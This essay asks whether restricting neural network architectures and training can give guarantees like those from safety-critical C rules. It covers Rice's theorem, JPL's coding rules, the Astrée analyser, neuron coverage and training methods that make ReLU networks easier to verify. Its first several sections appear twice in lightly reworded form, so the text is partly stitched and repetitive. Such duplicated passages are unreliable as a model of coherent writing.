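# Design for analyzability as a precedent for constraining neural network architectures

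## Why critical software gives up expressiveness

Design for analyzability is the practice of building a system in a restricted form so that engineers can answer questions about its behaviour on every possible input, instead of testing a sample. The practice comes from software whose failure can kill people, such as the software in flight controls, car electronics, spacecraft and nuclear plants. Programmers in these fields often write in an ordinary language such as C but leave out the features that checking tools cannot analyze. They lose expressiveness, since some programs become awkward to write and a few impossible, but they can then prove, for example, that a flight-control program never divides by zero.

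Neural networks, the learned programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have begun to appear in similar places. Their designers also choose how large the network is, which mathematical operations it uses, how its parts connect, and whether it keeps changing after delivery. Would restricting these choices provide the same kind of guarantees, and what would be lost? The answer depends a good deal on why restrictions worked for C.

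### The limit that restriction gets round

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that explains why programmers have to give up expressiveness. The theorem covers questions about what a program does, rather than how its text looks, when the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Examples are whether a program stops on every input, whether it ever outputs zero, and whether it gives the same results as a particular other program. No program can answer any such question correctly for every program.

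The proof starts by supposing that a checker could always determine whether a program squares its input. For any program A and input i, we can write a program T that runs A on i, discards the result, and then squares its own input. T squares its input exactly when A stops on i. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops on any input, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do. The same argument works for the other questions.

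Everything hangs on the words "every program". Engineers can let the checker err on one side. An analysis is sound if it never reports a property as holding when it fails, and sound analyses are possible for any program, at the price of false alarms about code that is in fact fine. An analysis is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds; for arbitrary programs Rice's theorem rules out having both. The other way out is to stop accepting arbitrary programs. (Strictly speaking, a real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its states. There are far too many of them for this to help.)

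### Recursion, loops and what a tool can then compute

In 2006, Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed ten rules for safety-critical C in *The Power of Ten*. Some are close to style advice, such as keeping every function under about 60 lines. Others make the language less expressive by banning recursion, loops without a fixed upper bound, memory allocation after startup, and function pointers (variables that hold the address of a function to call).

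Recursion means that a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Every call in progress occupies some memory on what programmers call the stack, and a flight computer has only so much of it. To find out how much a program could need, draw an arrow from each function to each function it calls. This drawing is the call graph, and without recursion it contains no cycles. Write m(f) for the memory that one call of f takes. The most that f and everything below it can need is then

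S(f) = m(f) + the largest S(g) among the functions g that f calls.

Suppose "main" takes 40 bytes and calls "read" (60 bytes) and "steer" (80 bytes), and "steer" calls "filter" (120 bytes). Then S(filter) is 120, S(steer) is 200, S(read) is 60, and S(main) is 40 + 200 = 240 bytes, which no run of the program can exceed. If "filter" also calls "steer", the equation becomes S(steer) = 80 + 120 + S(steer), which no finite number satisfies. The tool would then have to work out from the data how deep the calls can go, which is the sort of question Rice's theorem covers.

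Loop bounds do the same for running time. If an outer loop runs at most 100 times and an inner one at most 50, the inner body runs at most 5,000 times, so the loops must finish. If each pass through the body takes at most 2 microseconds, they finish within 10 milliseconds. Where the number of passes depends on data, as when a program follows a chain of records, Holzmann has the programmer add a counter that triggers an error when it passes a preset limit. If a tool cannot prove the bound, the code breaks the rule and the programmer has to rewrite it, even if the loop would always have stopped. The restriction gets around Rice's theorem by excluding the hard cases instead of trying to decide them.

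The rules also depend on one another. An analysis tool may be unable to determine which function a function pointer will call, in which case it cannot show that the call graph has no cycles. Because the rules ban allocating new memory, only the stack can grow, so a bound on the stack also bounds total memory use.

Running time is much the harder of the two questions, even when the code follows every rule. Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues (2008) point out in *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* that bounding the running time of arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem, and that real-time code avoids this problem only because programmers bound its loops and recursion. Even then, the time for a single instruction on a modern processor can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what the processor did just before. On one Motorola chip, a slow fetch from main memory could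 even lead to a shorter total run than a fast one, because the fast fetch let the processor guess wrongly about a later branch. An analyser therefore cannot simply assume the slowest case at each step and add up the times.

### Astrée and the Airbus code

The Astrée analyser shows how well a restricted programming style and a tool designed for it can work together. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2007) describes work, first presented in 2003, that aimed to prove a family of control programs free of run-time errors (division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access outside an array). The programs all ran in a loop, reading the sensors, computing and writing outputs, and waiting for the next clock tick. They allocated no memory while running, used pointers only to pass arguments to functions, and had no recursion.

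Astrée works by abstract interpretation, which means it runs the program on descriptions of sets of numbers, such as "y lies between 1 and 5", rather than on particular numbers. If the description of y excludes zero, dividing by y is safe for all inputs. If the description is too loose and includes zero, Astrée has to raise an alarm, even if y is never actually zero. Astrée analyses each function afresh at every place that calls it, as if the function's text were pasted in there, so that it can distinguish what is true at one call from what is true at another. The absence of recursion helps because the pasting would otherwise never end.

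The main program had 132,000 lines of C (75,000 after preprocessing) and about 10,000 global variables. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues had reported in *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer* that their first analyser gave no false alarms on 10,000 lines, but it gave 1,200 on this program. Engineers have to clear each alarm by hand, and the group estimated that a 5% rate of false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear. After the group refined the tool, 11 alarms remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes when the tool reused results from an earlier run. The developers' page, ENS's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, reports that in November 2003 the tool completed a fully automatic proof for the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also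 132,000 lines long, in 1 hour 20 minutes.

This code was already restricted for reasons unrelated to Astrée. The researchers could not get even a library function changed to make the analysis easier, so they designed the tool around the existing style.

### What the word means

Analyzability is how little effort it takes to answer a stated question about a system's behaviour for all its inputs, using a given method of analysis. It depends on both the question and the method. The same C program can be analyzable for stack use but barely analyzable for running time, and the flight-control program became far more analyzable for run-time errors with a new version of the tool, although its code had not changed.

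An analyzable program can still be incorrect. Astrée can show that a program never overflows, but the program may still fly the aircraft badly. If the engineers had specified what good flying is, checking the program against that specification would be a separate task requiring its own effort.

A simple program can still be hard to analyze. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n above 2, and stop on finding them. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians some 350 years. Conversely, the Airbus code can be analyzed even though it is complex, with thousands of global variables.

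Testability is different again, because a test checks only one input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), a study of how to test neural networks, gives the example of a program that misbehaves on a single 32-bit value. The program is easy to test, but a random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting the fault. A tool that reads the condition in the code can find it at once.

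### Neural networks and the failure of code coverage

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function in the networks that verification tools handle is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no constant. Inputs of 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0.

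A training procedure sets the network's weights, rather than a programmer. It repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. As Pei and colleagues stress, developers influence the outcome only indirectly, through the training data and through features of the architecture such as the number of layers.

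The program that runs a trained neural network is exemplary by Holzmann's standards. For a feedforward network, where numbers pass once from the first layer to the last, the program is a few nested loops that multiply and add, and the layer sizes fix the loop bounds. It needs no recursion or dynamic memory allocation, it always terminates, and a tool can easily compute its stack use. But these properties don't show whether the network can distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. That depends on the weights, which the program treats as data.

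Ordinary testing practice has the same difficulty with neural networks. Testers of critical software measure structural coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed, to find code that no test has reached. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tried, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, written by employees of two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, reports the same problem in aviation, that coverage can't distinguish thorough testing from careless testing if a single test can reach 100%.

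Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead. A test covers a neuron if it drives the neuron's output above a threshold, and a single random input covered less than 10% of them. They then searched for inputs that would cover more neurons and make similar networks disagree. One of the faults they found was in a driving network that correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. So the measure is useful for finding faults. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the network's version of statement coverage, but I think the two are less alike than the name "neuron coverage" suggests.

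## Why critical software gives up expressiveness

Design for analyzability is the practice of building a system in a deliberately restricted form, so that engineers can determine how it behaves on every possible input instead of testing it on a sample. The practice comes from software for flight controls, car electronics, spacecraft and nuclear plants, where a failure can kill people. Programmers in these fields often write in an ordinary language such as C but leave out the features that a checking tool cannot analyse. The restricted language is less expressive, so some programs become awkward to write and a few impossible, but programmers can then prove, for example, that a flight-control program never divides by zero.

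Neural networks, the learned programs behind most current artificial intelligence, are now being used in similar places. Their designers also choose how large the network is, which mathematical operations it uses, how its parts connect, and whether it keeps changing after delivery. One can therefore ask whether limiting these choices would provide the same kind of guarantees, and what would be lost. The answer depends a good deal on why such limits worked for C.

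### The limit that restriction gets round

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that explains why programmers have to give anything up. If a question is about what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no program can answer it correctly for every program. Such questions include whether a program stops on every input, whether it ever outputs zero, and whether it gives the same results as a particular other program.

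The proof starts by supposing that a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. For any program A and any input i, we can write a new program T that first runs A on i, discards the result, and then squares T's own input. T squares its input exactly when A stops on i. The checker could therefore decide, for any program and any input, whether the program stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument works for the other questions.

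Everything hangs on the words "every program". Engineers can let the checker err on one side. An analysis is sound if it never reports a property as holding when it fails, and sound analyses are possible for any program, at the price of false alarms about code that is in fact fine. An analysis is complete if, given enough time, it always decides whether the property holds; for arbitrary programs Rice's theorem rules out having both. The other way out is to stop accepting arbitrary programs. (Strictly speaking, a real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its states. There are far too many of them for this to help.)

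### Recursion, loops and what a tool can then compute

In *The Power of Ten* (2006), Holzmann, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), proposed ten rules for safety-critical C. Some are mostly matters of style, such as keeping every function under about 60 lines. Others make the language less expressive by banning recursion, loops without a fixed upper bound, memory allocation after startup, and function pointers (variables that hold the address of a function to call).

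Recursion means that a function calls itself, directly or through other functions. Every call in progress occupies some memory on what programmers call the stack, and a flight computer has only so much of it. To find out how much a program could need, draw an arrow from each function to each function it calls. This drawing is the call graph, and without recursion it contains no cycles. Write m(f) for the memory that one call of f takes. The most that f and everything below it can need is then

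S(f) = m(f) + the largest S(g) among the functions g that f calls.

Suppose "main" takes 40 bytes of stack and calls "read" (60 bytes) and "steer" (80 bytes), and "steer" calls "filter" (120 bytes). Then S(filter) is 120, S(steer) is 80 + 120 = 200, S(read) is 60, and S(main) is 40 + 200 = 240, so no run of the program can use more than 240 bytes. If "filter" also calls "steer", the equation becomes S(steer) = 80 + 120 + S(steer), which no finite number satisfies. The tool would then have to work out from the data how deep the calls can go, which is the sort of question Rice's theorem is about.

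Loop bounds do the same for running time. If an outer loop runs at most 100 times and an inner one at most 50 times per outer pass, the inner body runs at most 5,000 times, so the loops must end. If each pass through that body takes at most 2 microseconds, they end within 10 milliseconds. Where the number of passes depends on data, as when a program follows a chain of records, Holzmann suggests adding a counter that triggers an error when it passes a preset limit. If a tool cannot prove the bound, the code breaks the rule and the programmer has to rewrite it, even if the loop would always have stopped. The restriction avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem because it excludes the hard cases, so no tool has to decide them.

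The rules also depend on one another. A function pointer may prevent a tool from determining which function the program will call, and then the tool can no longer show that the call graph has no cycles. The ban on allocating new memory leaves the stack as the only memory that can grow, so a bound on the stack also bounds total memory use.

Running time is much the harder of the two questions, even with every rule in force. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) points out that bounding the running time of arbitrary programs would solve the halting problem, and that real-time code avoids this difficulty only because programmers bound its loops and recursion. Even then, the time a modern processor takes for a single instruction can vary by several orders of magnitude, depending on what it did just before. On one Motorola chip, a slow fetch from main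 memory could make the total run shorter than a fast one would, because the fast fetch let the processor guess wrongly about a later branch. An analyser therefore cannot simply assume the slowest time for each step and add up the times.

### Astrée and the Airbus code

The Astrée analyser shows how much a tool can prove when it is designed for programs written in a restricted style. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2007) describe it in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, having first presented the work in 2003. They wanted to prove that a family of control programs was free of run-time errors (division by zero, arithmetic overflow and access outside an array). Every program ran in a loop, reading the sensors, computing outputs, writing them and waiting for the next clock tick. The programs did not request memory while running or use recursion, and they used pointers only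 to pass arguments to functions.

Astrée works by abstract interpretation. It runs the program on descriptions of sets of numbers, such as "y lies between 1 and 5", rather than on particular numbers. If the description of y excludes zero, dividing by y is safe for all inputs. If the description is too loose and includes zero, Astrée has to raise an alarm, even if y is never actually zero. Astrée also analyses each function afresh at every place that calls it, as if the function's text were pasted there, so that it can separate what is true at one call from what is true at another. The absence of recursion helps here because the pasting would otherwise never end.

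The main program had 132,000 lines of C (75,000 after preprocessing) and about 10,000 global variables. *Design and Implementation of a Special-Purpose Static Program Analyzer*, by Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, had reported that the group's first analyser gave no false alarms on 10,000 lines. On the main program, it gave 1,200. Engineers have to clear each alarm by hand, and the group estimated that a 5% rate of false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines would take several person-years to clear. After the group refined the tool, 11 alarms remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. A run took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary PC, or 40 minutes when the tool reused results from an earlier run. *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the developers' page at ENS, reports a fully automatic proof in November 2003 for the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines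 long, which took 1 hour 20 minutes.

The researchers designed Astrée around a restricted programming style that was already in use, because they could not even suggest changes to the library functions to make the analysis easier.

### What the word means

Analyzability is how easily a given method of analysis can answer a stated question about a system's behaviour for all its inputs. It depends on both the question and the method. The same C program can be analyzable for stack use but barely analyzable for running time. A new version of the tool made the flight-control program far more analyzable for run-time errors, even though the program's code hadn't changed.

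An analyzable program can still be incorrect. Astrée can show that a program never overflows, but the program may still fly the aircraft badly. If the engineers had specified what good flying is, proving that the program meets that specification would be a separate problem requiring a different amount of effort.

Simple code can still be hard to analyze. A few lines can search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n above 2, and stop on finding them. Proving that this program never stops means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians some 350 years. The Airbus code can be analyzed even though it is complex, with thousands of global variables.

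Testability is different again, because a test concerns one input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017), a study of how to test neural networks, gives the example of a program that misbehaves on a single 32-bit value. Tests are easy to run on this program, but a random test has about one chance in four billion of hitting the fault. A tool that reads the condition in the code can find the fault at once.

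### Neural networks and the failure of code coverage

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Its computing units, called neurons, are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and applies a non-linear function to the sum. The most common such function in the networks that verification tools handle is ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and no constant, the inputs 3 and 4 give 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0.

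A neural network's weights are set by a training procedure, not written by developers. The procedure repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Pei and colleagues stress that developers influence the outcome only indirectly, through the training data and through the architecture, such as the number of layers.

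The program that runs a trained network is exemplary by Holzmann's standards. For a simple feedforward network, it consists of a few nested loops that multiply and add, with bounds fixed by the layer sizes. It uses no recursion, allocates no memory as it runs, and always terminates, and a tool can easily compute its stack use. But these properties don't help determine whether the network can tell a white trailer from a bright sky, because that depends on the weights, which the code treats as data.

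Neural networks also cause problems for ordinary software testing. Testers of critical software measure structural coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that their tests have executed. A low figure means that the tests have missed some of the code. Pei and colleagues found that for most of the networks they tried, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics firm, reports the same difficulty in aviation, where full coverage no longer distinguishes thorough testing from careless testing if a single test can reach it.

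Pei's group proposed counting neurons instead. A test covers a neuron if it drives the neuron's output above a threshold, and a single random input covered less than 10% of neurons. They then searched for inputs that would cover more neurons and also make similar networks disagree. Among the faults they found was a driving network that correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker. The measure is therefore useful for finding faults, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) treats it as the network's version of statement coverage. The analogy is limited, because a programmer writes each statement for a purpose, while a network's behavior depends on which neurons are on together. Each added neuron can double the number of combinations, so a set of tests may switch on every neuron and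 still produce almost none of the combinations. Anyone who wants to verify a network for all inputs has to deal with them.

### Four conditions behind the precedent

Trading expressiveness for analyzability requires a written specification as well as a list of forbidden constructs. The specification states what the system must or must not do, precisely enough to check against. Astrée's developers needed little work to produce theirs, because the rules of C and of machine arithmetic already determine which operations are errors, and the tool could extract the conditions from the source code. Aviation standards go further and call for written requirements that an auditor can trace to the code. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a neural network's intended behaviour emerges from training instead, and that people cannot interpret its weights well enough to link them to requirements.

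The restriction also has to remove power that the task doesn't need. A control loop that reads sensors and sets outputs has little use for recursion or for memory that grows. When JPL (2009) built Holzmann's rules into a laboratory-wide coding standard, it expected no measurable effect on schedule or cost for newly written code, and rising effort for older code. This was a forecast by the people who wanted the standard. Other tasks need more of that power. Airbus also has avionics software in which many tasks run interleaved, 1.6 million lines in one example, and ANR's *INS*, a page of the French research-funding agency, describes finding run-time errors there as "much harder". The researchers had to develop a separate analyser for it.

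The restriction must also help some analyser. Holzmann complained about guidelines with well over a hundred rules, some of them about white space, which don't help a tool. MISRA C is a more serious set of restrictions, defining a subset of C that Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018) trace to the car industry in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development*. Yet some of its guidelines are undecidable, meaning that no tool can always tell whether a program obeys them. According to *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability*, some of these have decidable approximations that would not constrain programmers too much. The gain is large when tool and style match. Souyris and Delmas, both Airbus engineers, wrote in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that Astrée is far more precise than general-purpose analysers on the class of programs for which its developers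 specialised it.

Finally, a customer or regulator has to demand the result. In Holzmann's experience, most coding guidelines had little effect on what developers did. MISRA C fared better. *A Rationale-Based Classification* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) counts 175 guidelines in it and calls it a de facto standard in several industries where safety and security are paramount. At JPL, project teams must apply in writing to break a mandatory rule, and experts from outside the project judge the request. For Airbus, even a handful of false alarms was too many, and Souyris and Delmas describe having to reduce the number to zero "for safety and industrial reasons", whereas a research group without such a customer might well have stopped at 11.

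## What makes a neural network hard to verify, and training that makes it easier

A neural network verifier takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a property of outputs, and checks whether f(x) has the property for every x in X. In practice, it searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. Either finding a counterexample or proving that none exists settles the question.

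Most of the research concerns local robustness. Take a picture that the network labels correctly, and let X contain every picture that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel. The network is robust at that picture if it gives all of X the same label. Many networks are far from robust. An attacker can change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Local robustness is also easy to specify, because it requires only the correct label and a value for ε, whereas it is far from clear how to specify "recognises every pedestrian".

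Given enough time, some methods always reach the right answer about a feedforward ReLU network. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because such a network is not an arbitrary program. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, with the proof that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network on it, but every known method of finding one, or proving that none exists, takes exponential time in the worst case.

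Neural networks with ReLU neurons are hard to verify because the neurons can do logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then max(0, a + b − 1) equals 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − a swaps 0 and 1. For any logical formula, one can combine these operations into a network that evaluates it. Checking whether some input makes the network output 1 is then the same as checking whether the formula can ever be true, and computer scientists know no fast general method for that.

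The worst case may not be typical, though. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, stress that people often solve NP-hard problems in practice. ReLU verification can be translated into a mixed-integer linear program, and solvers for these programs have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. So it makes sense to ask which networks are easy to verify, and whether training can deliberately produce them.

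### A network with one unstable neuron

Consider a network with one input x, which lies between −1 and 1, two neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x + 2), h2 = ReLU(x), y = h1 − h2.

We want to prove that y > 0.5. The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges, as Astrée does. The sum x + 2 lies in [1, 3], which is all positive, so h1 also lies in [1, 3]. The sum x lies in [−1, 1], so h2 lies in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic therefore gives y a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0 and an upper bound of 3 − 0 = 3. This range includes values below 0.5, so the method can't prove that y > 0.5.

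The property still holds. For y to reach 0, h1 and h2 would both have to be 1, but h1 is 1 at x = −1 and h2 is 1 at x = 1. Interval arithmetic does not account for both neurons having the same input x.

Now look at h2 separately for negative and positive x. If x lies in [−1, 0], then h2 is 0 and h1 lies in [1, 2], so y lies in [1, 2]. If x lies in [0, 1], then h1 lies in [2, 3] and h2 in [0, 1], so y lies in [1, 3]. Both ranges are above 0.5, which proves the property. (In the second case y is in fact always 2, so the range is still loose, but it is good enough.)

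Splitting helped because h2 is an unstable neuron, one that is on for some inputs in the range and off for others. h1 is stable because it is on for every x in the range. Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds, and if the bounds don't settle the question, they pick an unstable neuron, split on it, and repeat the process on each half. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is a linear function of its input and linear programming gives an exact answer, so the method is complete. A method that computes bounds once and stops can still be sound, but it is incomplete because it may end with "unknown", much as Astrée may raise a false alarm.

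With n unstable neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ cases, so ten neurons give up to 1,024 and a hundred give up to about 10³⁰. The network's total size matters less than how many of its neurons are unstable. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, will probably be much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable.

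Better bounds reduce the need to split. The CROWN family of methods bounds each unstable ReLU above and below by straight lines, then uses those lines to bound the output in terms of the input. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2. So y is at least (x + 2) − (x + 1)/2 = x/2 + 3/2, which is at least 1 on this range. This proves the property without splitting. Unlike interval arithmetic, this calculation keeps x in the formula until the end.

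To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of CROWN's intermediate bounds with interval bounds, which made the final bounds much looser on deep networks. On a standard test network with two layers of 256 neurons, they needed no replacement, so the final bounds were the same as CROWN's. With four layers the bounds were off by about 4 to 6, and with six layers by more than 700. All of these bounds were sound, but one that is off by 700 is unlikely to prove anything.

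### Training for stability

Ordinary training has no reason to avoid unstable neurons. Xiao's group added one. For each neuron, let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on its sum before the ReLU. The product l·u is positive if both bounds have the same sign, which makes the neuron stable, and negative if zero lies between them. The group added the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

for every neuron to the error that training tries to reduce. In the small network above, h1 has bounds 1 and 3, so its term is −tanh(4), or almost −1. For h2, with bounds −1 and 1, the term is −tanh(0) = 0. Training can lower the total by moving the bounds of h2 to one side of zero. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is cheap, and because it can only overestimate the number of unstable neurons, no unstable neuron escapes the penalty.

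They also made the weights sparse, meaning that many of them are zero, which leaves the verifier with fewer variables to handle. They did this in two standard steps, first penalizing the absolute size of the weights during training and then setting to zero any weight whose absolute size was below 0.001.

The stability term encourages neurons to be stable only within a small box around each training picture, so different pictures can still switch on different neurons. If every neuron were stable over all possible inputs, the whole network would be one linear function and would recognise very little. The term is a milder restriction than a ban on recursion, because it doesn't restrict the network's form and it discourages instability without forbidding it. It also guarantees less, since some neurons will still be unstable after training and someone still has to run the verifier on each picture.

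### Training on the bounds themselves

Another approach trains the network so that even interval arithmetic can prove the property. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) credits this method, interval bound propagation, to Gowal and colleagues. The method describes each range by a centre and a radius. A layer with weights W and constants b turns the centre μ into Wμ + b and the radius r into |W|r, where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 4, each of which may be off by up to 0.1, the centre of its sum is 6 − 4 = 2 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the sum lies between 1.7 and 2.3.

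At the last layer, these ranges give a guaranteed minimum for the gap between the correct label's score and each other label's score. If every minimum is positive, the label cannot change. Certified training adjusts the weights to increase these minimums, and it can use the usual training methods because the calculation uses only multiplications and additions. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), all recent leading methods of certified training are based on interval bounds.

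Interval bounds are loose, so training has to guard against combinations that can't occur, like h1 = 1 together with h2 = 1 above. This lowers the network's accuracy, because it has to pass a cruder test than robustness itself. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) cites several later methods that try to recover some of that accuracy. One computes intervals only for a small box inside the permitted region, placed where an attack is likely. Another, TAPS, combines interval training with adversarial training, in which the network trains on the worst perturbed pictures that a search can find. When the training bounds no longer cover the whole region, a stronger verifier has to supply the proof afterwards.

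Some of these proofs work well only for networks trained to suit them. According to Xiao and colleagues, Raghunathan and colleagues found that their certification method was significantly less effective on a network trained for a rival method, and that the rival method was also less effective on a network trained for theirs. As with Astrée, the tool has to match the style of what it analyzes, but here training can fit the network to the tool.

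### Consistent neurons, pruned weights and gentler ReLUs

The stability term depends on bounds for a particular ε, and its benefit can fade when ε changes. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no bounds during training. For each training picture, it searches for a nearby picture on which the neurons behave as differently as possible, and it penalises the difference. Counting the neurons that switch would give no useful gradient for training, so the method measures the angle between the two sets of sums in each layer. The method prepares the network for a verifier but proves nothing by itself, because it only samples the region around each picture.

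They tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. On a network with 1.9 million parameters and ε = 0.2 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the verifier proved robustness for 46.3% of the images. For networks trained by three other methods, including the stability term, it proved robustness for at most 2.3%. Accuracy was almost the same, at 99.0% for the new method and 99.1% to 99.3% for the others. At ε = 0.3, however, the verifier proved nothing for any of the four networks, although the new method had kept more than half of the neurons stable. If half the neurons remain unstable, there are still far too many cases to check.

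A network can also be made easier to verify after it has been trained. In *VNN*, Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024) take the layers in order and solve a linear program for each, making the weights as sparse as possible while keeping the network's labels unchanged on a set of validation images. The labels are guaranteed to stay the same only on those images, and the MNIST set had 200. On a large network with looser settings, accuracy fell to 80%.

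One of their experiments shows that such a procedure can make a network more robust as well as easier to analyse. They ran a complete verifier on the original and sparse versions of a network with two layers of 50 neurons. It had to settle 1,800 questions about whether small changes to a given picture could change its label to a given wrong one. The verifier ran out of time on 954 questions for the original network and on 288 for the sparse one. In 269 cases it proved the sparse network robust where the original was not, and it never found the opposite. So a count of successful proofs combines two gains, one from a function that really was more robust and one from a function that was easier to analyse.

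Designers can also replace the ordinary ReLU with a parametric ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by an adjustable slope instead of setting them to zero. The closer the slope is to 1, the straighter the function, and the more tightly a verifier can enclose it between straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, the upper line lies 0.5 above an ordinary ReLU at zero, but only 0.25 above a parametric ReLU with slope 0.5. *Verification-friendly Networks*, by Leofante and colleagues (2023), reports a tenfold reduction in verification effort and 30% to 100% fewer timeouts without loss of accuracy.

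### What these methods gain and what they cost

The table gives results before and after each change. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and ε = 8/255 means that each colour value in a photograph can change by up to 8 steps out of 255. "Proved" is the certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the network labels correctly with a proof of robustness. The networks, verifiers and time limits differ between rows, so results can be compared within a row but hardly across rows.

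| Change | Pictures and ε | Accuracy | Proved | Mean time per picture | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse weights | MNIST, 0.1 | 99.2% → 99.0% | 19% → 89% | 2,970 s → 12 s | Xiao and colleagues |
| Stability term | MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9% → 98.7% | 92% → 94% | 6.4 s → 0.5 s | Xiao and colleagues |
| Stability term | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6% → 61.1% | 45.5% → 45.9% | 13.5 s after | Xiao and colleagues |
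| Stability term | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7% → 40.5% | 7.1% → 20.3% | 22.3 s after | Xiao and colleagues |
| Consistency added to stability term | MNIST, 0.2 | 99.3% → 98.8% | 1.5% → 88.5% | 113 s → 16 s | Liu and colleagues |
| Sparse weights after training | MNIST, 0.02 | about the same | 5.5% → 69% | 325 s → 140 s | Baninajjar and colleagues |

In the first row, the "before" figures come from only 100 pictures, because the verifier could take up to an hour on each. All of Xiao's networks were trained adversarially, which is why their accuracy on CIFAR-10 is so low even before the change. Networks trained without a robustness requirement classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly.

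The drawback is negligible on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10. In the row for 8/255, the network trained without the stability term withstood a strong attack on 31.3% of the pictures, and the verifier proved robustness for 7.1%. The true figure lay somewhere between, because a failed attack doesn't prove robustness and a verifier can run out of time on a robust picture. With the stability term, the figures were 26.8% and 20.3%. The network had probably become somewhat less robust, but its owners knew much more about how robust it was. A C programmer who avoids recursion makes a similar trade but usually gives up less. Xiao's group suspected that a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 may need more unstable neurons than their method leaves.

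If so, CIFAR-10 fails one of the conditions behind the software precedent, which is that the restriction should remove only power the task doesn't need. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the evidence is a few small networks from 2018. Even then, methods that train directly on bounds did better. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the best certified accuracy at 2/255 was 53.9%, by Wong and colleagues, with 68.3% ordinary accuracy. Near 8/255 it was 35.2%, by Mirman and colleagues, with 54.2% ordinary accuracy, measured on 500 images. Liu's group, working at 2/255, kept up to 80.1% of the neurons stable in a CIFAR-10 network of 2.4 million parameters, in comparisons where ordinary accuracy was between 77% and 84%.

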